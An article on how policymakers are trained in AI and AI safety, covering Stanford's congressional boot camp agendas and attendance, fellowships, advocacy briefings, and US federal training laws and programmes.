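# AI safety training for policymakers: courses, fellowships and what evaluations have found

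## What counts as AI training for policymakers, and why it arose

AI training for policymakers teaches people in government who make or prepare public policy about artificial intelligence and its risks. Some of these people are elected, but far more are legislators' aides, committee lawyers, civil servants, regulators and diplomats. Universities, governments and nonprofits have offered them short courses since the mid-2010s, at first on computer security and later on AI. The subject also includes placing outside specialists in government offices for a fixed period, because both practices respond to the complaint that the people who write the rules for technology do not understand it well enough.

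AI safety is the study and practice of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them and their deliberate use to cause catastrophe. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer the development and use of AI. AI literacy means only understanding enough to use, buy or judge an AI system sensibly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of data on the field from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), defines literacy to include a basic grasp of how the technology works, how to operate it and the risks of using it. Those risks clearly include a chatbot inventing a legal citation, but less obviously a model helping somebody build a weapon, so an official could finish a good literacy course without hearing anything about AI safety.

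### What an office does with technical knowledge

Legislative aides spend much of their time advising members on subjects that neither has studied. Travis Moore handled roughly 1,700 vote recommendations in six years working for Representative Henry Waxman. According to Roll Call's *Tech Fellowship Expands After Embarrassing Facebook Hearing* (2018), one of the hardest concerned a disputed provision in a cybersecurity bill. Moore could not find anyone among the thousands of congressional staff who could explain it to him. He later founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices.

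Congressional work involves more than votes. Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, asked ten TechCongress fellows which tools they had used in their offices. Seven mentioned letters from members to agencies or companies, six had staffed hearings, five had taken part in office meetings with outsiders, and only two had worked on bills. Technical knowledge seems most useful in the meetings. Some committee offices receive a nearly constant stream of visitors who want something, and a person who has built software can tell when a visitor's claim about what is technically possible is wrong. Shorr carried out the evaluation for TechCongress and was not looking for failures, so his list of tasks is more trustworthy than the praise that accompanies it.

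Civil servants use the same knowledge when they write the detailed rules under a statute and when they buy software. In 2024 a Senate committee worked on the PREPARED for AI Act, a bill to guide how federal agencies buy and use AI. Officials who cannot tell whether a vendor's claims are sound will have trouble carrying out any such law.

### Teaching officials, or placing specialists

An office can gain knowledge by teaching the people who already work there or by bringing in someone who already has it. Stanford University's boot camp for congressional staff takes the first approach, with a few days of lectures and laboratory visits. An example of the second is Allison Jia, a Stanford computer science graduate who joined the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on a ten-week fellowship in the summer of 2024 and worked on the procurement bill just mentioned. She told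 the interviewer for Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024) that when she objected to a definition in the text, she did the research and made her case, and her colleagues changed it.

A course gives a little knowledge to many people who already know how to move a bill through a committee, while a placement gives one office a lot of knowledge, for as long as the fellow stays, from someone who may know nothing about bills. It isn't obvious which is worth more. One fellow with policy experience told Shorr that being an activist had mattered more to success in Congress than being an engineer, and Shorr concluded that fellows know far more than an office can use. If that is right, giving an experienced aide a modest amount of knowledge might provide most of the benefit. But a three-day course is unlikely to equip that aide to catch a false claim about encryption during a meeting.

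Many AI courses resemble training for policymakers but take students and professionals who only hope to work in policy one day. These courses may supply future staff, but their effect on government depends on who gets hired later. Placement fellowships often begin with a similar course, as Jia's did, but fellows then work in a policy office, which students on an ordinary course may never do.

A briefing is narrower than a course. An expert tells officials what they need to know about a particular matter, often because a decision is near. On September 14, 2026, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of the most advanced AI models, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. A senator might leave such a briefing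 well informed about those topics but no better able to judge new ones, which training is supposed to help with.

Lobbying, in the ordinary, non-statutory sense, is contact with officials that aims to influence a particular decision. Russell Wald, one of the founders of the Stanford boot camp, distinguished its teaching from lobbying in VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*, saying its purpose was to give staff the tools for critical thinking, not to tell them what to do. He also distinguished it from what Microsoft and Google offer congressional staff, on the grounds that companies ultimately want to sell their products. This second distinction is reasonable but incomplete, because the university's own programme has included speakers from Silicon Valley, among them a director of research at Google in 2022.

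### A hard case: the briefing with a request attached

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. By its own account, it has briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers on this danger since November 2024, as well as the Prime Minister's office. One adviser had met over 70 lawmakers by mid-May 2025, split almost evenly between the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI (2026) reports that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries, plus more than 90 US congressional offices.

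Much of what happens in such a meeting looks like training. A legislator who has never heard the argument that people could lose control of AI can hear it explained and ask questions. García Martínez describes the aim as building common knowledge of the risks. These meetings may also be the only instruction on the subject that some legislators get. When a resigning Anthropic researcher's warning alarmed Congress in September 2026, the policy adviser Sam Silverman said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time.

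But ControlAI's staff also use the meeting to ask the parliamentarian to support binding regulation in public. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) reports the group's count of 125 signatories to its statement by May 5, 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that ControlAI also drafted the bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK parliament. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has shared a draft bill with Democratic and Republican congressional offices.

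These briefings are therefore advocacy that includes some instruction. Teaching and campaigning differ in what counts as success. If a legislator followed the whole argument, disagreed with it and declined to sign, a teacher could still be satisfied, but a campaigner could not. Whether the legislator pays for the meeting doesn't change this, and neither does whether ControlAI is right about the danger, because lobbying can be entirely accurate.

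The test is imperfect, because a course that spends most of its hours on catastrophic risk reflects someone's judgement about what matters, and participants will absorb that judgement even if nobody asks them to sign a statement.

### The shortage of technical staff

Congress once employed its own technical advisers, in response to a complaint much like today's. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett protested that committees relied for expert advice on the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to supply independent advice, and over the next two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

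In 1995, the office, which had a budget of $22 million, became a target of a new drive to shrink the government. Critics said that its reports took too long for the pace of legislation and that some were biased, but their main objection was that other bodies did the same work. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that a last attempt to save it in the Senate failed by 54 votes to 45. The office closed on September 29, 1995, according to Houghton's *In Memoriam* (1995) in the Congressional Record.

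Congress never repealed the statute, so it could bring back the Office of Technology Assessment by funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final spending act left the money out. Congress has still received technical advice since the office closed. The Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 it set up a science and technology office with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. A revived Office of Technology Assessment also might not do what courses and fellowships try to do, because it was best known for long reports, and an aide with a vote the next morning needs someone to ask.

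Such people are scarce in Congress, although the figures are rough. In 2018 Moore told Roll Call that his group had identified only seven legislative staffers, across both chambers, with a background in technology. However, Moore runs a programme that supplies such staffers, "background" could mean many things, and the count is now eight years old. Casey Burgat of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Nextgov's *Is Congress expanding its knowledge to meet oversight demands?* (2018) that the Judiciary Committee had about 25 policy staff for every communications aide in 2001 and about five by 2018. The ratio could have fallen because the committee hired press officers, lost experts, or both, but either way the balance of its work had shifted towards communications.

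The figures for new doctorates are firmer. According to Stanford HAI, 1.96 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government in 2024, up from a low of 0.7 percent in 2021. The survey behind these percentages recorded 288 new PhDs going to industry in 2024 and 145 to academia, which leaves nine for government, compared with two in 2021.

Not all nine will work on policy, since some government jobs are in research laboratories. But the figure also misses people who enter government later in their careers, as many TechCongress fellows do, and the many useful technologists who have no doctorate. It best indicates where specialists go first, which is mostly to the companies that government would have to regulate.

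### The Zuckerberg hearings

Moore illustrates the harm done by the shortage with Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress in April 2018. Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, appeared after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited data from the site. A joint Senate hearing on April 10, *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2018), and a House hearing the next day lasted about ten hours in total. Most people remember only a few seconds, in which Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could sustain a business model in which users do not pay and Zuckerberg answered, "Senator, we run ads." The exchange became a joke about old men and the internet.

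Hatch's question is poor evidence because it was in his script, and his prepared opening statement had already explained that websites which charge nothing must extract value some other way. He thought this acceptable so long as they were open about it. His office published the statement as *In Facebook Hearing, Hatch Calls for Thoughtful Discussion About Transparency* (2018). A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *CNN anchors, trolls dunk on Sen. Orrin Hatch* (2018), argued the next day that he had been leading the witness towards a point about transparency, and the script strongly supports that reading.

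The stronger argument draws on the rest of the ten hours of hearings. Moore complained that members could not even agree on what the problem was. A TechCongress fellow who had prepared a member for the hearings told Shorr that Congress failed to press Zuckerberg because its offices lacked technical staff. Moore and the fellow both had a stake in that diagnosis, and the fellow advised Moore to cite the hearings from then on as proof that the programme was necessary.

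Partisan conflict, as well as ignorance, can spoil a hearing, and no course will fix that. Nextgov reported that when executives from Facebook, YouTube and Twitter appeared before the House Judiciary Committee that July, Republicans spent much of the session accusing them of bias against conservatives while Democrats rebutted the charge. Legislators do learn, though. After another hearing three years later, Jesse Lehrich of the campaign group Accountable Tech told Michigan Public (2021) that the senators were "worlds ahead" of the Congress of 2018. Three years of scandals and press coverage might explain that as easily as any training.

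### A short chronology

Fellowships that send scientists to Congress, such as those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, are older than any of the AI programmes. The AI programmes followed in roughly this order.

- 2014: Stanford holds its first boot camp for congressional staff, on cybersecurity. Somebody on the Intelligence Committee had told the organisers that lifting staff from a three to a five out of ten would be a service to the nation.
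- 2015–16: TechCongress takes on its first two fellows. Roll Call dates the start to 2015, and Shorr calls them the class of 2016.
- 2019: Stanford runs its first boot camp on AI alone.
- Early 2020s: courses devoted to AI safety appear, as do fellowships for specialists in AI and other emerging technologies, among them that of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit.
- 2023: in the first summer after the release of ChatGPT, applications to the Stanford boot camp rise by 40 percent. The organisers find room for four more people, 28 instead of 24, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dozens of congressional staffers descend on Stanford for AI boot camp*. Stanford also starts the student fellowship that later took Jia to the Senate.
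- 2026: the latest boot camp runs from August 10 to 12, by the dates on Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four weeks later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigns with his warning, dozens of lawmakers promote proposals to regulate AI models, and Senator Bernie Sanders invites his colleagues to a private briefing on the risks.

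## University short courses and boot camps

A short executive course is for people who already hold senior or responsible posts. It usually takes place at a university and lasts no more than a few weeks. Policymakers who take one hear lectures from academics, get to know one another, rarely sit an exam, and then return to the same job. A boot camp is a shorter version that lasts one to a few days and is usually residential. Stanford's boot camp for congressional staff is the best documented, partly because the university publishes its agendas and congressional staff must disclose trips that outsiders pay for.

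### From cybersecurity to AI

According to Stanford HAI, Amy Zegart, Herb Lin and Russell Wald founded the boot camp in 2014. Its first subject was cybersecurity, which suited the founders' backgrounds. Zegart studies American intelligence, and Wald managed national security and government affairs at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, before he moved to HAI.

Accounts differ about when the boot camp became a course on AI. VentureBeat dates the first AI-focused boot camp to 2019, and Stanford HAI (2023) says it launched that year with 24 attendees. But HAI's booklet for the 2022 course includes a photograph of "the 2019 cohort of the Hoover Institution Boot Camp on Cyber & AI", so the 2019 course also covered cybersecurity. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff and their travel, treats 2022 as the first year. Most likely, the course covered only cybersecurity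 in 2014, had added AI by 2019, and covered only AI from 2022.

### Three days on campus

Applicants must be permanent staff at middle or senior level, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*. The organisers do not accept congressional fellows or offer remote participation. They look for a mix of race, gender, party and chamber, and Wald also wants a mix of subjects. "You don't want everyone coming from the Senate Intelligence Committee, right?" he told VentureBeat.

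Stanford pays for the return flight from Washington, a hotel near the campus, meals and local transport. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* lists a total cost of $51,349 for the 24 staffers who travelled in 2022, or roughly $2,140 each. That total presumably excludes the cost of the professors' time.

House travel rules make a university a convenient host. The form that Stanford filed with the House Clerk (2025) requires a sponsor to declare one of three things: that it is an institution of higher education, that it employs no registered federal lobbyist or foreign agent, or that it does employ one but the trip is to a one-day event that the lobbyist had almost no part in arranging. A university can therefore host staff for three days, which a company with lobbyists cannot do.

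On the first day of the 2025 course, the staff were due to leave Washington at 7 a.m., land in San Francisco at 9:50 and start class at 11, according to the itinerary in a travel filing with the House Clerk. Most sessions last an hour and have two or three speakers and a Stanford moderator. HAI's staff open the second and third mornings by reviewing the previous day's main concepts and taking questions. There are laboratory visits between lectures, and each day ends with a dinner, often with a well-known speaker. Everyone who completes the course gets a Stanford certificate.

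Wald refuses to hold the course in Washington, although that would avoid the flights. He argued to VentureBeat that someone whose child has a cold will skip a session in Washington, whereas getting on a plane is a commitment. He is probably right about attendance. The course also takes place in the middle of Silicon Valley, where some of the speakers work.

Participants don't write code. Wald thinks having officials build a model is counterproductive, and would rather they learned what the technology can and can't do and how it affects society. That seems a sensible use of three days for people whose job is to question engineers, although participants must take most of the technical claims on trust.

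In 2023 the staff also spent three hours in a simulated National Security Council, making decisions about the use of AI in a crisis. Stanford HAI (2024) and Stanford HAI (2025) advertised the simulation again in identical words, which is only weak evidence that it took place in those years. The 2022 and 2026 agendas don't include a simulation. Without it, the boot camp consists of lectures, panels, conversations and tours, and participants never have to make a decision and see it go wrong. Courses devoted to AI safety rely much more heavily on such exercises.

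### Who goes

LegiStorm took its attendance figures from the participant lists in House and Senate travel disclosures. The 2026 figures come from the 24 staff biographies in Stanford HAI's booklet for that year.

| Year | Staffers | Democratic | Republican | No party given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| 2023 | 32 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| 2024 | 27 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 2026 | 24 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

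The 2024 group included aides to Speaker Mike Johnson and to House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. LegiStorm's article came out before the 2025 course, which ran from August 11 to 13.

The counts are approximate. HAI gives 28 staffers for 2023, four fewer than LegiStorm, and its running total of 76 up to that summer adds up only if 28 is right (24 in 2019, 24 in 2022 and 28 in 2023). The lists in the disclosures may include people who dropped out. Similarly, HAI's 2022 booklet has 26 biographies, but 24 staffers travelled to the course. The 2026 figure also comes from a booklet printed beforehand, so it could be slightly too high.

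Even by LegiStorm's higher count, 83 staffers attended over three summers, fewer than one for every six members of Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who has a master's degree in AI and chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, is the only member whose office appears in both the 2022 and 2026 booklets. So the boot camp reaches new offices, but an office that sent someone in 2022 may well have lost that person since.

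The mix of staffers has also shifted away from committees, which do much of the drafting of bills. Twelve of the 26 people in the 2022 booklet worked for committees, compared with three of the 24 in 2026. Of the others in 2026, 19 worked in members' personal offices and two for Republican policy groups. Stanford stated on its 2025 form that every House invitee had "jurisdictional oversight on artificial intelligence", but AI now touches so many subjects that this excludes hardly anyone. The 2026 list includes a health aide, an adviser on energy and the environment, and the chief clerk of the Senate Appropriations Committee.

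None of the 24 biographies mentions a degree in computer science. The staffer who leads on AI for Obernolte studied medieval history and international relations. If a three-day boot camp can help anyone, it can help these staffers most, because they already work on AI but have no technical training.

HAI cites the later careers of past participants. One person from the early courses joined President Biden's cabinet (VentureBeat presumes it was Katherine Tai, the trade representative), and others took leading posts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and in the White House science office. But the future cabinet member already worked for the House Ways and Means Committee when she attended, and a course that selects ambitious senior aides will have successful alumni regardless of what it teaches them.

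### The agendas of 2022 and 2026

Excluding dinners, the staff had a little over 17 hours of sessions and visits in each year. HAI's two booklets divide the time as follows.

| Subject | August 2022 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening lecture | Basic concepts, from neural networks to general AI | The case for human-centred AI |
| How AI is built | Data; foundation models | Data; chips; energy |
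| Safety and rules | "Mitigating Risk: Implementing Safe and Robust AI" | The same session; governance of AI; updating old laws |
| Work | 45-minute lecture | Dinner lecture |
| Public services | Health; schools; AI in government | Health; schools; AI in government |
| Security | Intelligence; competition with China | One 90-minute session on national security |
| Society and culture | Disinformation; arts; addiction; climate | None |
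| New uses | None | Robotics; scientific discovery; AI agents |
| Industry | Panel of executives and advisers | Panel of investors and a company adviser |
| Visits | Virtual reality laboratory | Robotics centre; SLAC, a national physics laboratory |
| Main dinner | Democracy, disinformation and digital authoritarianism | "The New American Industrial Era" |

In 2022 the first speaker, Peter Norvig, explained gradient descent, the procedure by which a neural network learns, and the difference between narrow and general AI. A later session introduced foundation models, large models that developers train once on a huge amount of data and then adapt to many tasks. The 2026 programme has no direct equivalent of either lesson. James Landay, HAI's director, opened it by arguing that developers should involve doctors, lawyers, social scientists and the communities concerned from the start. The organisers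 may have judged that all applicants would already know the basics, since ChatGPT had come out in the meantime. If they were wrong, some participants spent three days without the foundation that Wald told VentureBeat in 2023 was the start of the curriculum.

The new sessions match the industry's concerns quite closely. The hour on chips covers the trade-off between computing power and energy use, and why computing power matters for national competitiveness. The hour on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, begins with travel bookings and prescription refills and goes on to lost jobs, security holes and how much control to delegate. In 2022 the climate session covered how AI could help against global warming and how much carbon AI itself emitted. The nearest equivalent in 2026 is about finding enough electricity for frontier AI, with warming as a side issue.

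Disinformation lost the most time. In 2022 it had two and a half hours, made up of an hour on deepfakes and the main dinner, where the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice spoke about democracy. In 2026 it had no session of its own. Rice spoke at the main dinner again, this time with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, about how the United States could design and assemble all its AI technology at home. The booklets contain no explanation for the change. It might reflect a different mood in Washington, or the organisers might simply have responded to what staffers asked for.

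The session descriptions are imperfect evidence of what the professors said, because HAI reuses them. In the 2026 booklet, the first day's descriptions still carry the 2025 date, "Monday, August 11", and parts of the national security description repeat the 2022 text on espionage. The professors may have changed their talks more than HAI changed the booklet.

### How much time goes to severe risk

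In both years, the description of "Mitigating Risk: Implementing Safe and Robust AI" is about driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft, though the title suggests that it is the session on AI safety. Developers of such systems must handle biased inputs, changing conditions and decisions that nobody can explain, and determine how much risk is acceptable. Mykel Kochenderfer, who taught the session both times, is a professor of aeronautics whose early work led to a system for preventing mid-air collisions.

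This is safety in the engineering sense, which matters for air travel. It is also somewhat relevant to severe AI risk, because developers of advanced AI models, like aircraft designers, must work out how to test a system for conditions it has never met. But aircraft designers know what they want an aircraft to do, and the worst case is a crash. As described, the hour does not cover AI models that pursue aims their developers did not intend or that help someone make a weapon.

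Neither booklet has a session on loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The phrase "existential risk" appears once in the 2022 booklet, in a joke in the biography of HAI's head of content. The closest sessions in 2026 were the hour on agents and the hour on governance. The governance session covered government institutes that evaluate AI and laws that limit how developers build models. One of its speakers, Rob Reich, had recently been senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, and the moderator of the agents session had built a test of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. If both hours are counted in full, severe risk took up two of the 17 hours, but the real share was probably smaller.

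The best defence of this allocation is that most of what congressional staff handle is unrelated to catastrophe. An aide is far more likely to need to know about liability for a faulty medical device next month than about a superintelligent system. The boot camp is also openly a survey course, and in 2022, before ChatGPT, few people in Congress would have asked for more on catastrophic risk.

By 2026 that defence had weakened. VentureBeat reported that in the summer of 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer was already planning a series of forums for senators, with existential risk among the topics. Daniel Park, policy counsel to Senator Josh Hawley and one of the staffers on the 2026 list, says in his biography that he is especially interested in AI alignment and control, meaning how to give AI systems the right aims and how to contain them if that fails.

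Stanford also has people who could teach it. On September 22, 2026, six weeks after the boot camp, Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* (2025) carried a notice of a new series in which three HAI scholars examined recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), unexpected behaviour by agents and whether a kill switch would help. Two of the three, Reich and the computer scientist Diyi Yang, had taught at the August boot camp. An hour on the same questions would have replaced one other boot camp session.

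### Company speakers and company trips

Executives have spoken at the programme every year since 2022. The 2022 speakers included James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Rachel Gillum of the software company Salesforce. Gillum returned in 2024 with Sarah Guo, who runs the venture capital firm Conviction. In 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, shared a stage with Rice.

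The 2026 industry panel consisted of Guo; Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Andy Song, a senior director at Google DeepMind. HAI had described it as a meeting of startup founders and technology executives who would think critically about the consequences of AI for society. Two of the three panelists worked for firms that invest in AI companies. Including Huang's dinner, staff spent about two and a half hours with business speakers, more than they spent on severe risk even on the most generous count.

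Sorting speakers into academics and executives also obscures the fact that some are both. H.-S. Philip Wong, who taught the session on chips as a Stanford professor, is chief scientist and an adviser at TSMC, the world's largest chip foundry. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded HAI, runs an AI company. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who spoke in both 2022 and 2026, chairs the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Much of the knowledge that makes them worth inviting comes from those jobs, but a staffer who reads only the job titles on the agenda would think Wong had no stake in chip policy.

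The university also has its own interest. In a 2026 letter welcoming the staff, Landay, Li and Wald argued that American leadership in AI requires "sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem", meaning public money for universities such as Stanford. They didn't ask for any particular vote, let alone hand legislators a draft bill, but their argument is still somewhat at odds with Wald's claim that the boot camp doesn't tell people what to think.

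House filings list Stanford University as the trip's sponsor. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds work on AI, moderated the 2022 industry panel and sat on HAI's advisory council. Whether such donors bias the teaching is part of a wider dispute about who pays for AI expertise in government.

The boot camp looks more independent next to its competitors. LegiStorm's *Privately Financed Travel Increasingly Focused on AI* (2024) counts 24 privately paid congressional trips in 2022 that listed AI as a purpose, about 80 in 2023, and 89 in the first months of 2024, before that year's boot camp. LegiStorm counts each traveller as a trip, and Stanford's course accounted for 24 in 2022, so it may have been the only source of such trips that year. Two years later it was one of many. LegiStorm's totals imply that the average cost of a trip rose from less than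 $2,000 in 2023 to more than $5,000 in 2024.

The journalist David Moore (2025) reports in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* that staffers took sponsored trips in the same month as that year's boot camp. The trips included conferences and company tours involving Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. In *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, Moore (2026) describes the Innovative Future Collective, whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The group has paid for staff to tour AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London.

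Some of the same firms take part in both company tours and Stanford's programme, where Perault of Andreessen Horowitz was on a panel. He shared the hour with two other panellists and a university moderator, and most of the programme's speakers were professors. On a company tour, staff hear mainly from the company. Stanford's programme is better teaching, though neither format gives much time to the industry's critics. Of Stanford's 2026 speakers, the closest to a critic was Deborah Raji, an expert on auditing AI systems and a fellow at a civil rights organisation.

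### Shorter courses, and courses with another name

Other universities have chosen to teach in Washington despite Wald's objection. Johns Hopkins University planned a one-day course there for about 50 congressional staffers on a Friday in July 2024, covering AI in government, national security and ethics, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). Princeton had held similar sessions in May and June that were also open to federal agency staff. The Johns Hopkins course was meant to reach nearly twice as many people in a day as Stanford's did in three, with no airfare to pay. The planned figure does not show how many stayed for the whole day.

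Stanford also runs one-day boot camps. On December 6, 2024, it held its first for a state legislature's staff, and 35 California state policymakers came by shuttle from Sacramento. HAI organised the day with two other Stanford centres, one for economic policy and one for regulation. It covered the governance of foundation models, AI in the state's schools and the use of AI in public services. State officials may well get more from such a course than congressional staff do, because the topics are closer to what they decide and travelling by bus costs very little.

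Online courses are cheaper still. HAI developed a self-paced course on AI for public servants with Stanford Online and Apolitical, a learning platform for governments, and supplies the lectures. More than 1,700 people had enrolled by January 2025, about 20 times as many as attended the congressional boot camp in the three summers that LegiStorm counted. Enrolling takes only a few minutes, however, and is weak evidence of how much anybody watched. Online students also miss the chance to get to know staffers from the other party, which HAI presents as a benefit of the boot camp.

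Some short courses are called fellowships. Georgetown University runs a six-week fellowship for congressional staff, and Imperial College London runs a fellowship for twenty senior UK civil servants. Participants keep their existing government jobs, so neither programme places a new specialist in an office. This makes both programmes short executive courses, longer than a boot camp and easier to fit around a job.

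The test also explains why Stanford does not admit congressional fellows, who usually leave when their term ends and take what they learned with them. Some stay in Congress, including Charlie Mlcek, who is on the 2026 list. He was an AI policy fellow with the House Energy and Commerce Committee before he became a legislative assistant to Representative Bob Latta, a permanent job that made him eligible.

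## Training that governments run or require

A government can train its own workforce by writing a course, paying a university to teach one, or requiring each office to arrange training. These programmes reach far more people than university boot camps do. More than 14,000 people registered for one webinar series for American government employees in autumn 2024, a few weeks after Stanford had taught 27 congressional aides. Most of those who registered probably have no say in how the country regulates AI. They work in offices that use or buy it, and the organisers chose subjects to suit that work.

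### Using, buying and governing AI

AI courses for government staff can have very different aims. Some teach staff to use AI tools. A caseworker who drafts letters with a chatbot, for example, needs to know that its output can include made-up facts, and which personal details she must not enter. Other courses help staff buy AI systems, and cover how to question a vendor's test results and who keeps the data when the contract ends. Training in governing AI is for people who decide what companies and the public may do with it. An official who writes rules for the developers of the most advanced models may never need to write a prompt, but she needs to know how those models could cause serious harm and which tests might reveal it.

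In April 2025 the White House (2025) announced two policies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend and operate. One covers using AI and the other covers buying it. The policy on use, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), gave the largest agencies 180 days to write an AI strategy. Each strategy must include a plan to train an "AI-ready workforce" and to achieve AI literacy among non-specialist staff who work with AI. The policy on buying gave another agency 100 days to plan guides for procurement staff, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

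The memo on use excludes the regulation of AI outside government, as well as work on standards for testing AI that the general public will use. These exclusions are reasonable for a memo about agencies' own software, but an official deciding what to demand of an AI company would find little help in either policy.

### The AI Training Act

The main American statute on the subject is the U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), usually shortened to the AI Training Act. MeriTalk reports that Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced it in July 2021 to help the employees who purchase AI understand the technology's risks and benefits. President Biden signed it on October 17, 2022.

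The Act covers employees of executive agencies who manage programmes, develop or test systems, handle contracts or logistics, or estimate costs. The head of an agency can add other staff. The Act exempts the Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Legislators and their aides aren't covered because they don't work for an executive agency. Officials who write regulations are covered only if they also do one of the listed jobs or their agency's head adds them.

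OMB's programme must cover six topics:

- the science underlying AI, including how it works
- the technological features of AI systems
- the ways AI can benefit the federal government
- the risks AI poses, "including discrimination and risks to privacy"
- ways to reduce those risks, including efforts to make AI reliable, safe and trustworthy
- future trends, including those for homeland and national security

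The Act therefore requires the training to cover risks, but the only ones it names are discrimination and loss of privacy. It introduces them with the word "including", so they are only examples, and OMB could also teach about loss of control or AI-assisted weapons without a change in the law.

The Act requires OMB to offer the training at least once a year, update it every two years, measure participation and collect feedback. It does not require employees to attend, or anyone to assess whether attendees learn anything. The Act expires in October 2032.

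The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, has run much of the training. Its 2023 series introduced the basics with Stanford HAI over ten days in September, and the CIO Council's *AI Training* advertised it to all federal employees. The 2024 series had 21 free one-hour webinars between September 4 and October 29. According to GSA's *2024 AI Community Of Practice Training Series for Government Employees* (2024), anyone in government could attend, whatever their job or previous knowledge, so GSA was already offering the training well beyond the staff whom the Act covers.

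The series had three tracks. George Washington University's law school taught seven sessions on purchasing, from the basics of federal contracts to a long-term buying strategy. Stanford HAI taught eight technical sessions, and a Princeton centre on technology policy taught six for leaders. Part of Princeton's opening session covered how to recognise misleading claims about AI, which is useful to both buyers and regulators. Stanford's track covered the technical basics that had no session of their own in its 2026 boot camp for congressional aides.

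GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reports more than 14,000 registrations from nearly 200 government organisations and an average satisfaction rating of 92 percent, but gives no attendance figure. An earlier FedScoop report put satisfaction to that point at 94 percent and said that registrations had risen by 41 percent. The satisfaction ratings measure whether people liked the sessions, not whether the training improved their work, such as the questions contracting officers ask vendors.

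### The American position in late 2026

The AI Training Act is still law, and its scope may widen. On June 5, 2025, Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, reintroduced a bill with a co-sponsor, the *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would extend the training to supervisors, managers and frontline staff in data and technology jobs (FedScoop, 2025). A year later it was still in committee, according to BillTrack50's tracking page, *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would reach many more people who work with AI, but regulators would qualify only if they were managers or had a technical job.

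Agencies can also download a general course from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM's *2026 AI Training* has ten packages of modules on the basics of AI and its responsible use in government. The file names are dated August 2025, so the material is probably more than a year old. That meets a legal requirement to update the training every two years, but the field changes every few months.

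GSA's *Mastering Agentic AI Systems* describes a much harder course, on AI agents, that met for an hour a week for nine weeks from July 14, 2026. Participants must be able to read technical material at the level of an intermediate software engineer. Before each session they read textbook chapters and take a quiz, and the instructor uses the results to correct misunderstandings, which makes this a better design than a lecture. Short quizzes during the session only check attendance, so a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. The course is about designing agents that work, and somebody writing rules for agents would probably lack the prerequisites.

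Local governments can also require training that federal law only makes available. In February 2026, Washington, DC, made AI training compulsory for all city employees and contractors. The DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *DC Becomes First Major U.S. City to Require Responsible AI Training* (2026) describes a free, self-paced course that clearly aims to teach people how to use generative AI tools safely and effectively.

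### The European literacy duty

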